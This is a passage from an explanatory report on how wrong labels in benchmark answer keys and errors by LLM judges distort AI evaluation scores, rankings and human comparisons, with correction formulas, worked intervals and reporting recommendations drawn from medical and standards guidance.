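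Researchers have to estimate the best weight from the audit itself, and with a small audit this can do more harm than good. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that for normally distributed data the method helps only if the correlation between error-prone and reliable answers is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of audited items. This minimum is 0.35 for ten items and 0.05 for 400. Marks of right and wrong aren't normally distributed, so the formula is only a guide here, but the correlation in the 400-item audit is about 0.83. Most benchmark keys are accurate enough for the correlation to exceed the minimum easily.

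This correction requires a random audit with correct answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) observes that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume the sampling plan doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer versions can allow it to. One-sided audits and reviewers who share the model's mistakes bias this correction, just as they bias any other.

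### Correcting scores from language-model judges

Language models that mark free-form answers make the same statistical problem more common. Instead of a single label error rate, a judge has a sensitivity, *q*₁, the share of correct answers it accepts, and a specificity, *q*₀, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. Lee and colleagues estimate both from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that people have also marked, and then use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

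true accuracy = (raw score + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

If both rates equal 1 − *e*, this correction reduces to the inversion formula. For the lenient judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the correction turns a raw score of 60% back into 50%.

Goldberg had already applied the formula to human judges. In the simulation where judges reported 64% instead of the true 70%, correction cut the mean squared error from 0.0037 to 0.0007, even though the corrected estimates varied more than the raw ones.

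Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and a random tenth of the human votes served as the calibration set. Across 100 random splits, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

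The people who mark the calibration set could instead mark a random sample of the model's answers, which would give an estimate without any judge. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the paper's formula implies that correction can be more precise than this only if both are above about 85% when the model is right half the time, or about 93% when it is right 90% of the time. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge.

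Lee and colleagues prefer inversion to prediction-powered inference because inversion still works when the calibration and test sets have different shares of correct answers. The lenient judge's raw score equals true accuracy when 75% of the answers are correct. A calibration set with that share would show no gap between the two, so prediction-powered inference would leave the 50%-accurate model's score at 60%. Inversion would still correct it to 50%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both sets.

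That condition can fail when researchers calibrate a judge on one model's answers and apply that calibration to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning exam. The table shows Gemma 3's lead in percentage points. The inversion column uses one calibration set for both models, and the last column uses a separate set for each.

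| Subject | Judge | True lead | Raw scores | Inversion | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In all four comparisons, inversion gave a worse result than the raw scores, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The formula divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, known as Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the estimated rates. In biology, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's.

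Even with separate calibration sets, inversion couldn't show which model was better in biology, where the interval with Mistral Large as judge ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but made its lead about three times too large. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. Checking *J* won't catch every error, though. In mathematics, the difference in *J* between the two models was within sampling error, yet inversion produced a false lead for Qwen.

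Researchers with a fixed answer key are in a better position. With 5% label error, *J* is 0.90, so inversion magnifies errors very little. Its main risk is that the model's errors match those in the labels. Prediction-powered inference avoids that risk, and it requires less human marking here than with a judge. A judge marks each model's own answers, so people have to mark a new calibration set for every model. On a benchmark with fixed questions, reviewers can establish the true answers for a random sample once, and researchers can then use them to correct the score of any model tested on it.

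## What label error does to comparisons between models and with human experts

People often argue that label error cancels out in comparisons between models. Every model is scored against the same answer key, so wrong labels should lower all the scores by about the same amount and leave the order unchanged. This is nearly right when the models' errors are independent of the label errors. If two models have true accuracies of 92% and 90% on a two-class test and 5% of the labels are wrong, their raw scores are 87.8% and 86.0%. The better model still leads, by 1.8 points instead of 2.

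The smaller lead takes more items to detect. If the two models answered separate samples, a two-point lead would take about 1,570 items per model to reach the usual 5% significance threshold with perfect labels, and about 2,700 with these labels. If they answered the same items, the number needed would rise by only about 23%, because label errors don't change which items the models disagree on.

Shared errors can reverse the order. From the gap formula,

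raw lead = true lead + *e* × (the difference between the two models' values of *s* − *r*).

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 93.5% if it repeats 80% of the wrong labels (*s* = 0.8) and gives the true answer on 10% of the mislabelled items (*r* = 0.1). A model with a true accuracy of 91% scores 88.5% if *s* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.7, five points lower although it is more accurate. At this error rate, a one-point true lead disappears once *s* − *r* is 0.2 higher for the less accurate model.

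Differences of that size do occur, but they mostly matter when models have close scores. On ImageNet, the wrong labels that Northcutt and colleagues corrected had raised NASNet's score relative to ResNet-18's by less than a point. Faulty grading can distort rankings more, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K.

### Two months of searches on eBay

Label error can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in search engines, where people judge whether each result is relevant to the query. They used the earlier inversion formula for imperfect judges, with separate accuracy rates for relevant and irrelevant results.

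Their main example compares eBay's search engine in January and February 2015. Outside judges assessed the top three results for 3,426 queries from the first month and 6,868 from the second. The share of relevant results rose from 62.6% to 63.85% (*p* = .011). A difference at least this large would arise about 1% of the time if nothing had changed. An in-house expert then re-judged 143 of the results. The outside judges had accepted 43 of the 59 that the expert considered relevant and rejected 67 of the other 84.

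Correcting for these error rates raised the scores to 80.5% and 82.8%, nearly doubling the gap, but the *p*-value rose to .841 and the difference was no longer significant. The expert's sample was so small that each corrected score had a standard error of about nine points. Goldberg and colleagues proved that their corrected test can make a significant difference nonsignificant, but not the reverse. If the judges' accuracy were known exactly, the correction would not change whether a difference was significant.

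The *p*-value of .841 seems too high, though, because the test treats the errors in the two months' scores as independent. Both scores rely on the same estimate of the judges' accuracy, so an error in that estimate moves them together and mostly cancels in the difference. A test that allowed for the shared estimate would give a corrected *p*-value of only about .02.

The original *p*-value of .011 is doubtful for a different reason. The calculation uses the spread of scores across queries, but its sample sizes, 10,278 and 20,604, are exactly three times the numbers of queries. Using the numbers of queries gives an uncorrected *p*-value of about .15, so the evidence for a change was probably weak regardless of the judges' error rates.

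Judge error would matter more if it had changed between the two months. The contractor may have used different people in February, and slightly more lenient judges could have produced the whole rise. Checking this would require a separate expert sample for each month. Goldberg and colleagues similarly point out that the correction can change the order of two systems only if judges of different accuracy assessed them, because when the error rates are the same, it rescales both scores in the same way.

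The paper's other example shows how the correction itself can fail. An earlier version, *Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (2017), calculated that separating the top two systems in a 2007 TREC search task would take 569,154 queries, while the task had 50. The 2018 version dropped this figure because the data were inconsistent. In the re-judged samples, the original judges had accepted only 45% of one system's relevant documents and 28% of the other's, yet they had rated more than half of each system's results relevant. These rates are incompatible if the judges also rejected most irrelevant documents, and the formula then gives both systems a perfect score. The re-judged documents were probably not typical of the results they were meant to correct.

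### Rankings of medical image models

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, tested whether restoring the disagreement that majority labels hide changes which model wins. If two of three radiologists see a collapsed lung in an X-ray, they count the image as two-thirds positive and one-third negative. Their version of ROC AUC is

soft AUC = Σ *pⱼ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/(*n*⁺*n*⁻),

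where *p* is an image's probability of being positive, the sum runs over all pairs in which the model ranks image *j* above image *i*, and *n*⁺ and *n*⁻ are the totals of *p* and 1 − *p*. With certain labels this is the ordinary AUC.

The researchers trained simple classifiers on top of four standard image networks, for 13 tasks with skin photographs and chest X-rays. By their published scores, switching to the soft measure changed which network scored highest on four tasks, or on five when they used average precision, which summarises precision at each positive in the ranked list. The paper lists three tasks from one X-ray set, VinDr, among its examples of changed winners, but on two of them VGG-16 led on both the ordinary and the soft measures.

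Many of these changes are between models with nearly equal scores. The team also re-scored ten models from a public chest X-ray leaderboard. For an enlarged heart, the leader on ordinary AUC fell to sixth on soft AUC, but it scored .832 compared with the new leader's .836. For collapsed lung tissue, the top two models swapped places, with soft scores identical to three decimals. The leader stayed the same for the other three conditions.

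Lionetti and colleagues also redrew the annotations at random 1,000 times to see how much the rankings changed. Soft rankings were significantly more stable on eight of nine tasks for average precision and three of nine for AUC. A stable ranking can still be wrong, because the soft measure averages over uncertain labels and identifies the more accurate model only if the annotators' votes are good estimates of the probability of disease. The results are good evidence that a narrow lead on majority labels shouldn't decide which model a hospital uses.

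### Radiologists and models on the same X-rays

Disagreement among labellers lowers experts' scores too, which complicates comparisons with people. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, describe the effect with a coin toss. If a share *p* of the labellers chose the majority label, they assume that another expert with similar training would match it with probability *p*. The expert's expected accuracy is then *p*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on *n* such items. If a share *m* of the majority labels are positive,

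expected F1 = 2*mp*/(2*mp* + 1 − *p*).

An expert should therefore score about 60% on items that split the labellers three to two. The chance of scoring at least 80% on 100 such items is roughly 1 in 60,000. F1 also depends on how common the positives are. With 90% agreement, the expected F1 is .90 if half the items are positive but only .15 if 1% are.

The main test used 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert data set. Five radiologists had labelled each one, and three others had read the same images independently. Elangovan and colleagues compared these three with GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini on nine findings. The three readers averaged about .95 accuracy where the five labellers were unanimous and .63 where they split three to two, close to the expected 1.0 and .60.

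The table shows the results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The column for a reader who always answers "yes" is calculated from the share of positives and isn't in the paper.

| Labellers' votes | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | F1 for always "yes" | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | .98 | .76 | .63 | .98 | .72 |
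| 4–1 | 105 | .93 | .86 | .83 | .90 | .77 |
| 3–2 | 50 | .72 | .75 | .73 | .67 | .62 |
| All | 500 | .93 | .78 | .69 | .93 | .72 |

The radiologists' F1 fell from .98 on the unanimous X-rays to .72 on the 50 most contested ones, where the labels were least certain. The four models stayed near .76. They therefore scored higher on F1 than the radiologists on the contested X-rays, but so would always answering "yes", at .73. On accuracy, the radiologists were ahead of Gemini 3 in every row.

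A pooled score can make a weak model look as good as experts when the score depends mostly on items the labellers disagreed about. For detecting an enlarged heart, Gemini 3's F1 on all 500 X-rays was .66, against .68 for the radiologists. On the X-rays where the labellers were unanimous, Gemini 3 scored .35 and the radiologists .70. The labellers disagreed on 145 of the roughly 151 positive X-rays, so the pooled F1 contains almost no information about the unanimous ones.

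This example is weaker than it looks, because the unanimous group contains only about six positives. Gemini 3's scores there correspond to finding four of the six and raising 13 false alarms. Finding one more positive would have lifted its F1 from .35 to .42. Pooled accuracy also showed the difference, at .75 for Gemini 3 and .81 for the radiologists. Support devices are better evidence, with a 26-point gap in accuracy on 345 unanimous X-rays. But the pooled scores there already show a 21-point gap, which makes clear that the model falls short of the experts.

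Elangovan and colleagues also found that scoring models on contested X-rays could put them in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked better than Gemini 3 on the three-to-two cases and worse on the unanimous ones. Results on a larger data set in the same paper, MNLI, suggest that small samples are part of the reason. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The accuracy of four language models ranged from 50% to 61% on 1,599 items that split five annotators three to two, and from 69% to 89% on 5,759 unanimous items. Disagreement narrowed the gaps between the models but left their order unchanged, just as independent errors do.

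### How far the coin-toss model holds

The coin-toss model fits the radiologists well on average but not on every finding. On support devices with a four-to-one vote, the model predicts a score of .80, but the radiologists scored .90. Five votes are a small sample, so 95% of radiologists might agree on an X-ray that happened to split four to one. The paper's mammogram data, from about 200,000 cases, can't be used to test the assumption because they include no independent reader. The researchers drew the "human" answers from the labels themselves, which guarantees a perfect human score on unanimous cases.

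Contested items can separate an expert from a random guesser unless agreement is close to an even split, so the claim that they can't also goes too far. Under the model itself, an expert scores 60% on three-to-two items and a guesser scores 50%, a difference that would reach significance with about 190 items each.

Elangovan and colleagues also extend the prediction from experts to "any classifier", human or machine, which is a bigger problem. An expert who resembles the labellers will vary in their answers as the labellers do, but a model can be consistent. In the earlier example of a population split 60 to 40, a model that always gives the more common answer matches a five-person panel's majority 68% of the time. This may have happened with the 76 X-rays that split the labellers three to two over fluid in the lungs, where Gemini 3 matched the majority 75% of the time and the radiologists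 60%. If the expected accuracy were 60%, a result like Gemini's would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, although one such result among so many comparisons isn't conclusive.

### Does agreement between annotators cap a model's score?

Boguslav and Cohen (2017) found no evidence that agreement between annotators is a ceiling on model performance, and listed 20 real systems that had exceeded it. Researchers still often treat it as a ceiling, on the grounds that a model can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, trace this belief through journal papers, university lectures and textbook slides.

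A model can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two annotators each give the more likely answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, independently. They agree with each other on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of questions. A model that always gives the more likely answer agrees with each of them 80% of the time, because its own answers don't vary and only the annotator's variation causes disagreement.

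Richie and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. Each item had a single number, *x*, and two simulated annotators answered "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A logistic regression trained on their answers had an average F1 of .67 against the annotators, compared with .58 between the two annotators.

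They then made the simulation more realistic by giving the annotators different thresholds for "yes", making their answers steadier, and hiding from the model a second variable that the annotators used. In some runs they also made the model's answers random. The model beat the annotators' agreement with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. All eight failures were in runs with a hidden variable, and seven of them involved a model with random answers. The researchers kept the hidden variable's influence modest, so these proportions aren't an estimate of how often real models win.

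Elangovan and colleagues reply that a model may beat people on uncertain labels by chance, since an expected accuracy of 60% on 100 items gives scores between 50% and 70% in 97% of samples. That variation could explain one result on a small test, but not an average advantage over 100 simulations, which Richie and colleagues found to be far beyond chance. The two papers are compatible on another point, however, because a model can agree with annotators unusually well on contested items and still be poor at clear ones.

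Agreement does imply a limit, but a higher one. If two annotators have the same tendencies, judge independently and agree on a share *A* of yes-or-no items, no model can be expected to agree with either of them on more than

(1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2

of the items. For 68% agreement, this gives the 80% in the example. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of annotations and with a language-model pipeline on 95.7%. The old rule would call that impossible, while the formula allows up to 96.2%. The limit concerns only agreement with people. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes, agreement doesn't prove that the annotations are valid.

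### What "better than human" can mean

Whether a model beats people depends on which people researchers test and how they score them. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), some benchmarks average the scores of individual judges, some score the judges' majority vote, some use agreement between annotators, and some test the researchers who built the data set. The choice can decide the result. A model that is right 95% of the time would beat each of the five 90%-accurate voters in the earlier example but lose to their majority vote, which is right 99% of the time. ImageNet's human baseline comes from one graduate student, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

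Label error can even reverse the ranking of a model and a human expert. Suppose both are right on 97.4% of a benchmark's correctly labelled items, and 5% of its labels are wrong. On the mislabelled items, the expert gives the true answer 90% of the time and the wrong label 5% of the time. The model has learned to reproduce the labellers' errors, so it gives the true answer 30% of the time and the wrong label 60% of the time. The expert's true accuracy is 97.0% and the model's is 94.0%, but their raw scores are 92.8% and 95.5%. A leaderboard would rank the model above the expert because the model matches more of the wrong labels.

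*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that the language models of its time had outperformed people. It found faults in the test data and in how researchers had measured human performance, many of them favouring the models, and concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance. It added that the same faulty comparisons couldn't show that people were still better.

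The bias can also favour people. On CheXpert, radiologists supplied both the labels and the human scores, so a mistake that radiologists tend to share would count as correct for them and against a model that avoided it. This probably matters little for a pacemaker, which is easy to see, but it could matter for pneumonia. To show that a model detects disease better than radiologists, researchers would need evidence beyond the X-ray, such as a CT scan or the patient's later course.

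## What to report alongside the raw score

A reader who sees only a raw score of 86% can't tell whether the model is right 82% of the time or 90%. Researchers could narrow that range by publishing the label error rate and how they estimated it, a corrected score and the assumption behind it, and an interval that accounts for both label error and sampling error. They could also split the results by how certain the labels are.

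The parts of this proposal come from different fields. Medical regulators ask for a description of the reference method, and for a range of results when the assumptions are in doubt. Lee and colleagues calculate intervals that include the uncertainty in a judge's error rates. Splitting results by how much annotators agree comes from research on disagreement. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* recommends it whenever experts don't score high on a benchmark. This requires several annotations per item. For each group of items, researchers would report the level of agreement, the number of annotations per item, the number of items and the share of positives.

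The paper also advises against judging a model on a pooled score below 80% on a two-class task. That cut-off is rough, since a spam filter that never flagged anything would score exactly 80% on the messages in the first example.

Lionetti and colleagues want researchers to publish the ordinary measure alongside one that counts annotators' votes, and to comment on any change in the ranking. They also ask benchmark creators to release the individual annotations, or at least the share of annotators behind each label. They acknowledge that releasing this data can raise privacy or legal problems, and that nobody has yet established what vote-based measures would change in the clinic.

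### What the REFORMS checklist asks

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 things that scientists should report when they use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Three of them are relevant to label error. Item 3a covers where the labels came from and how annotators produced them, and the guidelines in the *REFORMS checklist template* add who the annotators were. Item 3d is a definition of the outcome, which is needed because the recorded outcome is usually a stand-in for what researchers care about, as grade point average is for academic performance. Item 7b is an uncertainty estimate for every metric, along with how the researchers calculated it and why the method is valid.

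No item on the checklist requires a label error rate or a corrected score, so researchers could complete it without mentioning that 10% of their labels are wrong. A strict referee might still request this information under item 7b, since the usual confidence interval is valid for true accuracy only if the labels are right.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote the checklist for scientific studies rather than research that develops new models, though they think parts of it could be useful there too. Adding an item on label error might well lead more researchers to report it. Kapoor and colleagues cite an earlier checklist, introduced in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which recommended sharing code and data but didn't require it. The share of submitted papers that came with both rose from about half in 2018 to over 75% after the checklist was introduced, though some of that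 increase might have happened without it.

### Working out the interval

Suppose a model matches the labels on 860 of 1,000 items in a two-class test. The standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14/1,000), or 1.10 points, so the usual 95% interval is 86% plus or minus 2.2 points.

Reviewers then check a separate random sample of 200 items from the same benchmark and find ten wrong labels. This puts *e* at 5%, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or 1.54 points. If the errors are independent, inversion gives a corrected score of 90%. Its standard error combines the two sources of uncertainty:

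SE² = [SE(raw score)/(1 − 2*e*)]² + [(2 × raw score − 1) × SE(*e*)/(1 − 2*e*)²]².

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error | Multiplied by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, from 1,000 items | 1.10 points | 1/0.90 = 1.11 | 1.22 points |
| Label error rate, from 200 items | 1.54 points | 0.72/0.81 = 0.89 | 1.37 points |
| Both together | | √(1.22² + 1.37²) | 1.83 points |

The 95% interval is therefore 90% plus or minus 3.6 points, or 86.4% to 93.6%. More than half of the variance comes from the audit, which the usual interval leaves out. With 100,000 test items, the raw score's interval would shrink to plus or minus 0.2 points, but the corrected score's interval would still be plus or minus 2.7 points.

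The formula is an approximation, and with only ten errors, the inaccuracy matters. A more careful interval for *e* runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, which extends further above 5% than below it. Those rates would give corrected scores of 88.1% and 93.9%, so the corrected interval should also extend a little further up than down.

The ordinary interval, 83.8% to 88.2%, excludes both 90% and 82.4%, the corrected score under averaging, so it is too narrow whether the raw score is too low or too high. Even if the two effects cancelled and the raw score were right, the interval would still be too narrow, because the researchers couldn't know that.

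The wider interval also doesn't cover doubt about the assumption. If the assumption behind averaging is true, the corrected score is 82.4%, well outside the interval of 86.4% to 93.6%. The assumption therefore has to appear next to the score.

### These items or future ones

A score can describe how a model did on the items in a test or estimate how it would do on new items of the same kind. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the second quantity "generalized accuracy" in its 2026 report *AI 800-3*. According to a summary by Future Ethics, the report finds that evaluations often confuse the two, and that published confidence intervals often don't match the quantity they accompany.

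NIST illustrates its approach with 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. It uses generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how much of the variation in results comes from differences between questions and how much from a model answering the same question differently each time. This kind of analysis doesn't correct for label error by itself. If strong models keep missing a question because its label is wrong, the question looks very hard.

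The distinction changes how label error affects the interval. The model matched exactly 860 of the 1,000 labels, so the raw score has no sampling error as a description of those items. But the model's true accuracy on them is still unknown. The table shows the intervals when the 200 audited items are among the 1,000 tested.

| Target | Raw score | Corrected, assuming independent errors | Corrected, measured in the audit |
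|---|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 items | 86%, exactly | 90% ± 2.6 | 90% ± 2.7 |
| Future items | 86% ± 2.2 | 90% ± 3.2 | 90% ± 3.3 |

The interval for future items is narrower here than the 3.6 points from a separate audit. When a test set has unusually many wrong labels, its raw score tends to be low, but an audit of the same items also tends to find more errors, and the larger correction partly offsets the low score.

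The last column needs no assumption about independence. Suppose that, on the ten mislabelled items in the audit, the model gave the true answer nine times and repeated the wrong label once. Correcting the labels then raises its score on the audited items by eight items, or 4 points. Adding the 4 points to 86% gives 90%, as in the simple version of prediction-powered inference. Assuming independence would narrow the interval by only a tenth of a point, so researchers who have the model's answers to the audited items gain almost nothing from it.

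Readers often don't have the data they need to correct a raw score. Benchmark creators may publish an error rate without saying which items they checked, or a developer may publish a score without the model's answers. Readers then have to make an assumption to calculate a corrected score, or give a range instead.

### A completed example

The table shows two ways researchers might report the invented result from the separate audit. The first is for a model whose developer can show that its training labels came from an unrelated source. The second is for a model with undisclosed training data.

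| | Independence is plausible | The relationship is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the key | 860/1,000 = 86.0% (83.8–88.2%) | 860/1,000 = 86.0% (83.8–88.2%) |
| Source of the labels | Majority of five annotators, key version 1.0 | Majority of five annotators, key version 1.0 |
| Label errors | 10 of 200 random items = 5.0% (2.7–9.0%) | 10 of 200 random items = 5.0% (2.7–9.0%) |
| Audit method | Two experts per item, who did not see the model's answers | Two experts per item, who did not see the model's answers |
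| Assumption | The model is as likely to be right on wrongly labelled items as on the rest | None about how the mistakes are related |
| Corrected score | 90.0% | No single figure; 81–91% if *e* is exactly 5% |
| 95% interval for future items | 86.4–93.6% | 77–95% |

The range in the second version, 81% to 91%, follows from the rule that a raw score can't be off by more than *e*. Each end has a standard error of √(1.10² + 1.54²), or 1.89 points, and extending the range by 3.7 points at each end gives 77% to 95%. A larger audit would not help much, because the gap between the two original ends would remain. To shrink that gap, the researchers would have to fix some of the labels or find out how the model answered the mislabelled items.

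Even a range this wide shows that the model is far better than chance and that the result doesn't support a claim of 97% accuracy.

The same researchers could then split the results by the annotators' votes. In this example, half of the labels in each group are positive.

| Votes | Agreement with the key | Label errors in the audit | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 644/700 = 92.0% | 2 of 140 | 93.2% |
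| 4–1 | 156/200 = 78.0% | 3 of 40 | 82.9% |
| 3–2 | 60/100 = 60.0% | 5 of 20 | 70.0% |
| All | 860/1,000 = 86.0% | 10 of 200 | 90.0% |

The split casts some doubt on the corrected score of 90%. Half of the wrong labels are on three-to-two items, where the model also does worst, so the model is probably less likely to be right on a mislabelled item than on a typical one. If the errors are independent only within each group, the corrected score is the weighted average of the three groups' scores, 88.9%. The estimates for individual groups are much less precise. The 70% for the three-to-two items has an interval of more than 20 points on either side, which should be reported with it.

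### "Agreement" instead of "accuracy" in medical testing

Companies that want to sell a diagnostic test in the United States already follow a version of this practice. In its 2007 guidance, which isn't legally binding, the FDA reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, which it defines as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. If a company compares its test with a lesser standard, it makes the same calculations but calls the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement".

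The agency's 220-patient example shows that the change of name reflects a real difference. Its table compares the new test with both the older test and the reference standard.

| | Agreement with the older test | Accuracy against the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 40/44 = 90.9% (78.8–96.4%) | Sensitivity 44/51 = 86.3% (74.3–93.2%) |
| Negatives | 171/176 = 97.2% (93.5–98.8%) | Specificity 168/169 = 99.4% (96.7–99.9%) |

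Positive agreement is nearly five points higher than sensitivity, while negative agreement is about two points lower than specificity. The agency notes that its intervals for agreement ignore any variability in the older test. The usual interval around a benchmark score likewise ignores any variability in the labels.

The FDA also asks companies for the full two-by-two table, a description of the comparison method, and each result as a fraction as well as a percentage. It discourages them from relying on overall agreement alone. In another of its examples, two new tests each agree with an older one on 96.5% of 572 patients, but positive agreement is 67.8% for one and 97.6% for the other. Agreement also depends on how common the condition is. When the agency recalculated the 220-patient example with four times as many healthy people, positive agreement fell from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither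 test had changed.

The guidance also covers the case where nobody knows which correction to use. Statistical models can estimate accuracy without a reference standard, but different models can fit the data equally well and give very different estimates. The agency therefore recommends reporting the range of results from several models and sets of assumptions. The second version of the completed example reports such a range for a benchmark.

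Benchmark researchers could easily adopt the FDA's vocabulary by calling the raw score "agreement with the key". They wouldn't always have to, because the FDA leaves it to professional opinion and practice to decide what counts as a reference standard. A key that experts had thoroughly checked might qualify, and a score against it could fairly be called accuracy. The FDA's enforcement would be harder to copy, because developers can publish benchmark scores without the kind of clearance or approval that companies need from the agency.

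### Official guidance on evaluating AI

Recent official guidance on AI touches on issues close to label error but does not ask for a corrected score. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on running automated tests of language models. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. *Best Practice* recommends inspecting test items by hand where possible and documenting how accurate a benchmark's claims about itself are. Its paragraph on benchmark quality covers the diversity and number of items and the risk of contamination, but not wrong answers in the answer key. The document does not cover how to interpret results.

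The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and to check the grader for bias. An evaluator who did this would have the two error rates needed to correct the score, so publishing a corrected score would take little extra work. The network also points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test with a badly flawed answer key would arguably fail the internal validity requirement.

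In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US agency NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *AI 800-2*, a draft of voluntary practices. The international network based its document partly on that draft. NIST's other report, *AI 800-3*, covers the statistics of uncertainty, so it would be a natural place to add the label error rate as another term in the interval.

Leaderboards and model cards generally list a model, a benchmark and a score, but not the benchmark's label error rate. A reader who wants that rate has to look for it in separate research on the benchmark.

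### Objections to corrected scores

Critics can fairly say that a corrected score depends on an assumption, and that developers will choose whichever assumption raises their model's score most. Most would prefer inversion to averaging, since it gives the higher score. They could also gain by overstating the label error rate. If strict reviewers put *e* at 8% instead of 5%, the corrected score in the example would rise from 90% to 92.9%.

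Reading a raw score as accuracy also requires an assumption, that label errors are absent or cancel out. The benchmark's owner can take the choice of correction away from developers by commissioning the audit, fixing the method before seeing any results and applying the same correction to every model. If the owner uses inversion with a single error rate, the order of the models stays the same, so a developer can't move up the leaderboard by arguing for a higher *e*. Researchers should still report the raw score and its fraction, so that readers can undo a correction they don't accept.

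Audits also cost money. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on 200 items, the audit takes about 67 hours of work, and research-level mathematics would take far longer. But one audit serves every model tested on the benchmark, so the owner pays only once. Auditing more items can also be a better use of money than adding new ones. In the example, auditing another 200 items would narrow the corrected interval from 3.6 points to 3.1, while writing and labelling another 1,000 test items would narrow it only to 3.2. Very small audits are less useful. Reviewers who found no errors in 50 random items could rule out an error rate above about 6%, but they couldn't rule out a rate of 3%.

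A third worry is that old scores stop being comparable. This applies more to changing the key than to adjusting the score, because an adjustment leaves the raw score unchanged. When owners do change the key, they can give it a version number, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, and keep the old key available. If developers have saved their models' answers, anyone can rescore them under either version, including those from models that can no longer be run. Without saved answers, a chart that joins scores from the two versions will show progress where only the key has changed.

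Researchers should fix the labels instead of adjusting the scores when they have the resources to do so. Corrected labels improve every later use of the benchmark and require no assumption about how the model's mistakes relate to the label errors. Checking every label takes only five times as much work as auditing 200 if the test has 1,000 items, but 250 times as much for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. For most users of a benchmark that size, adjusting the score is the only practical option.

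Even a repair that covers every item leaves some errors, so the repaired key also needs a random audit. If a large enough audit put the remaining error rate at 1%, no model's raw score could be off by more than a point, which is less than the 1.1-point standard error from sampling 1,000 items. The researchers could then publish the raw score and the error rate without a correction. They would still need to split the results wherever annotators disagree because the definition is unsettled.
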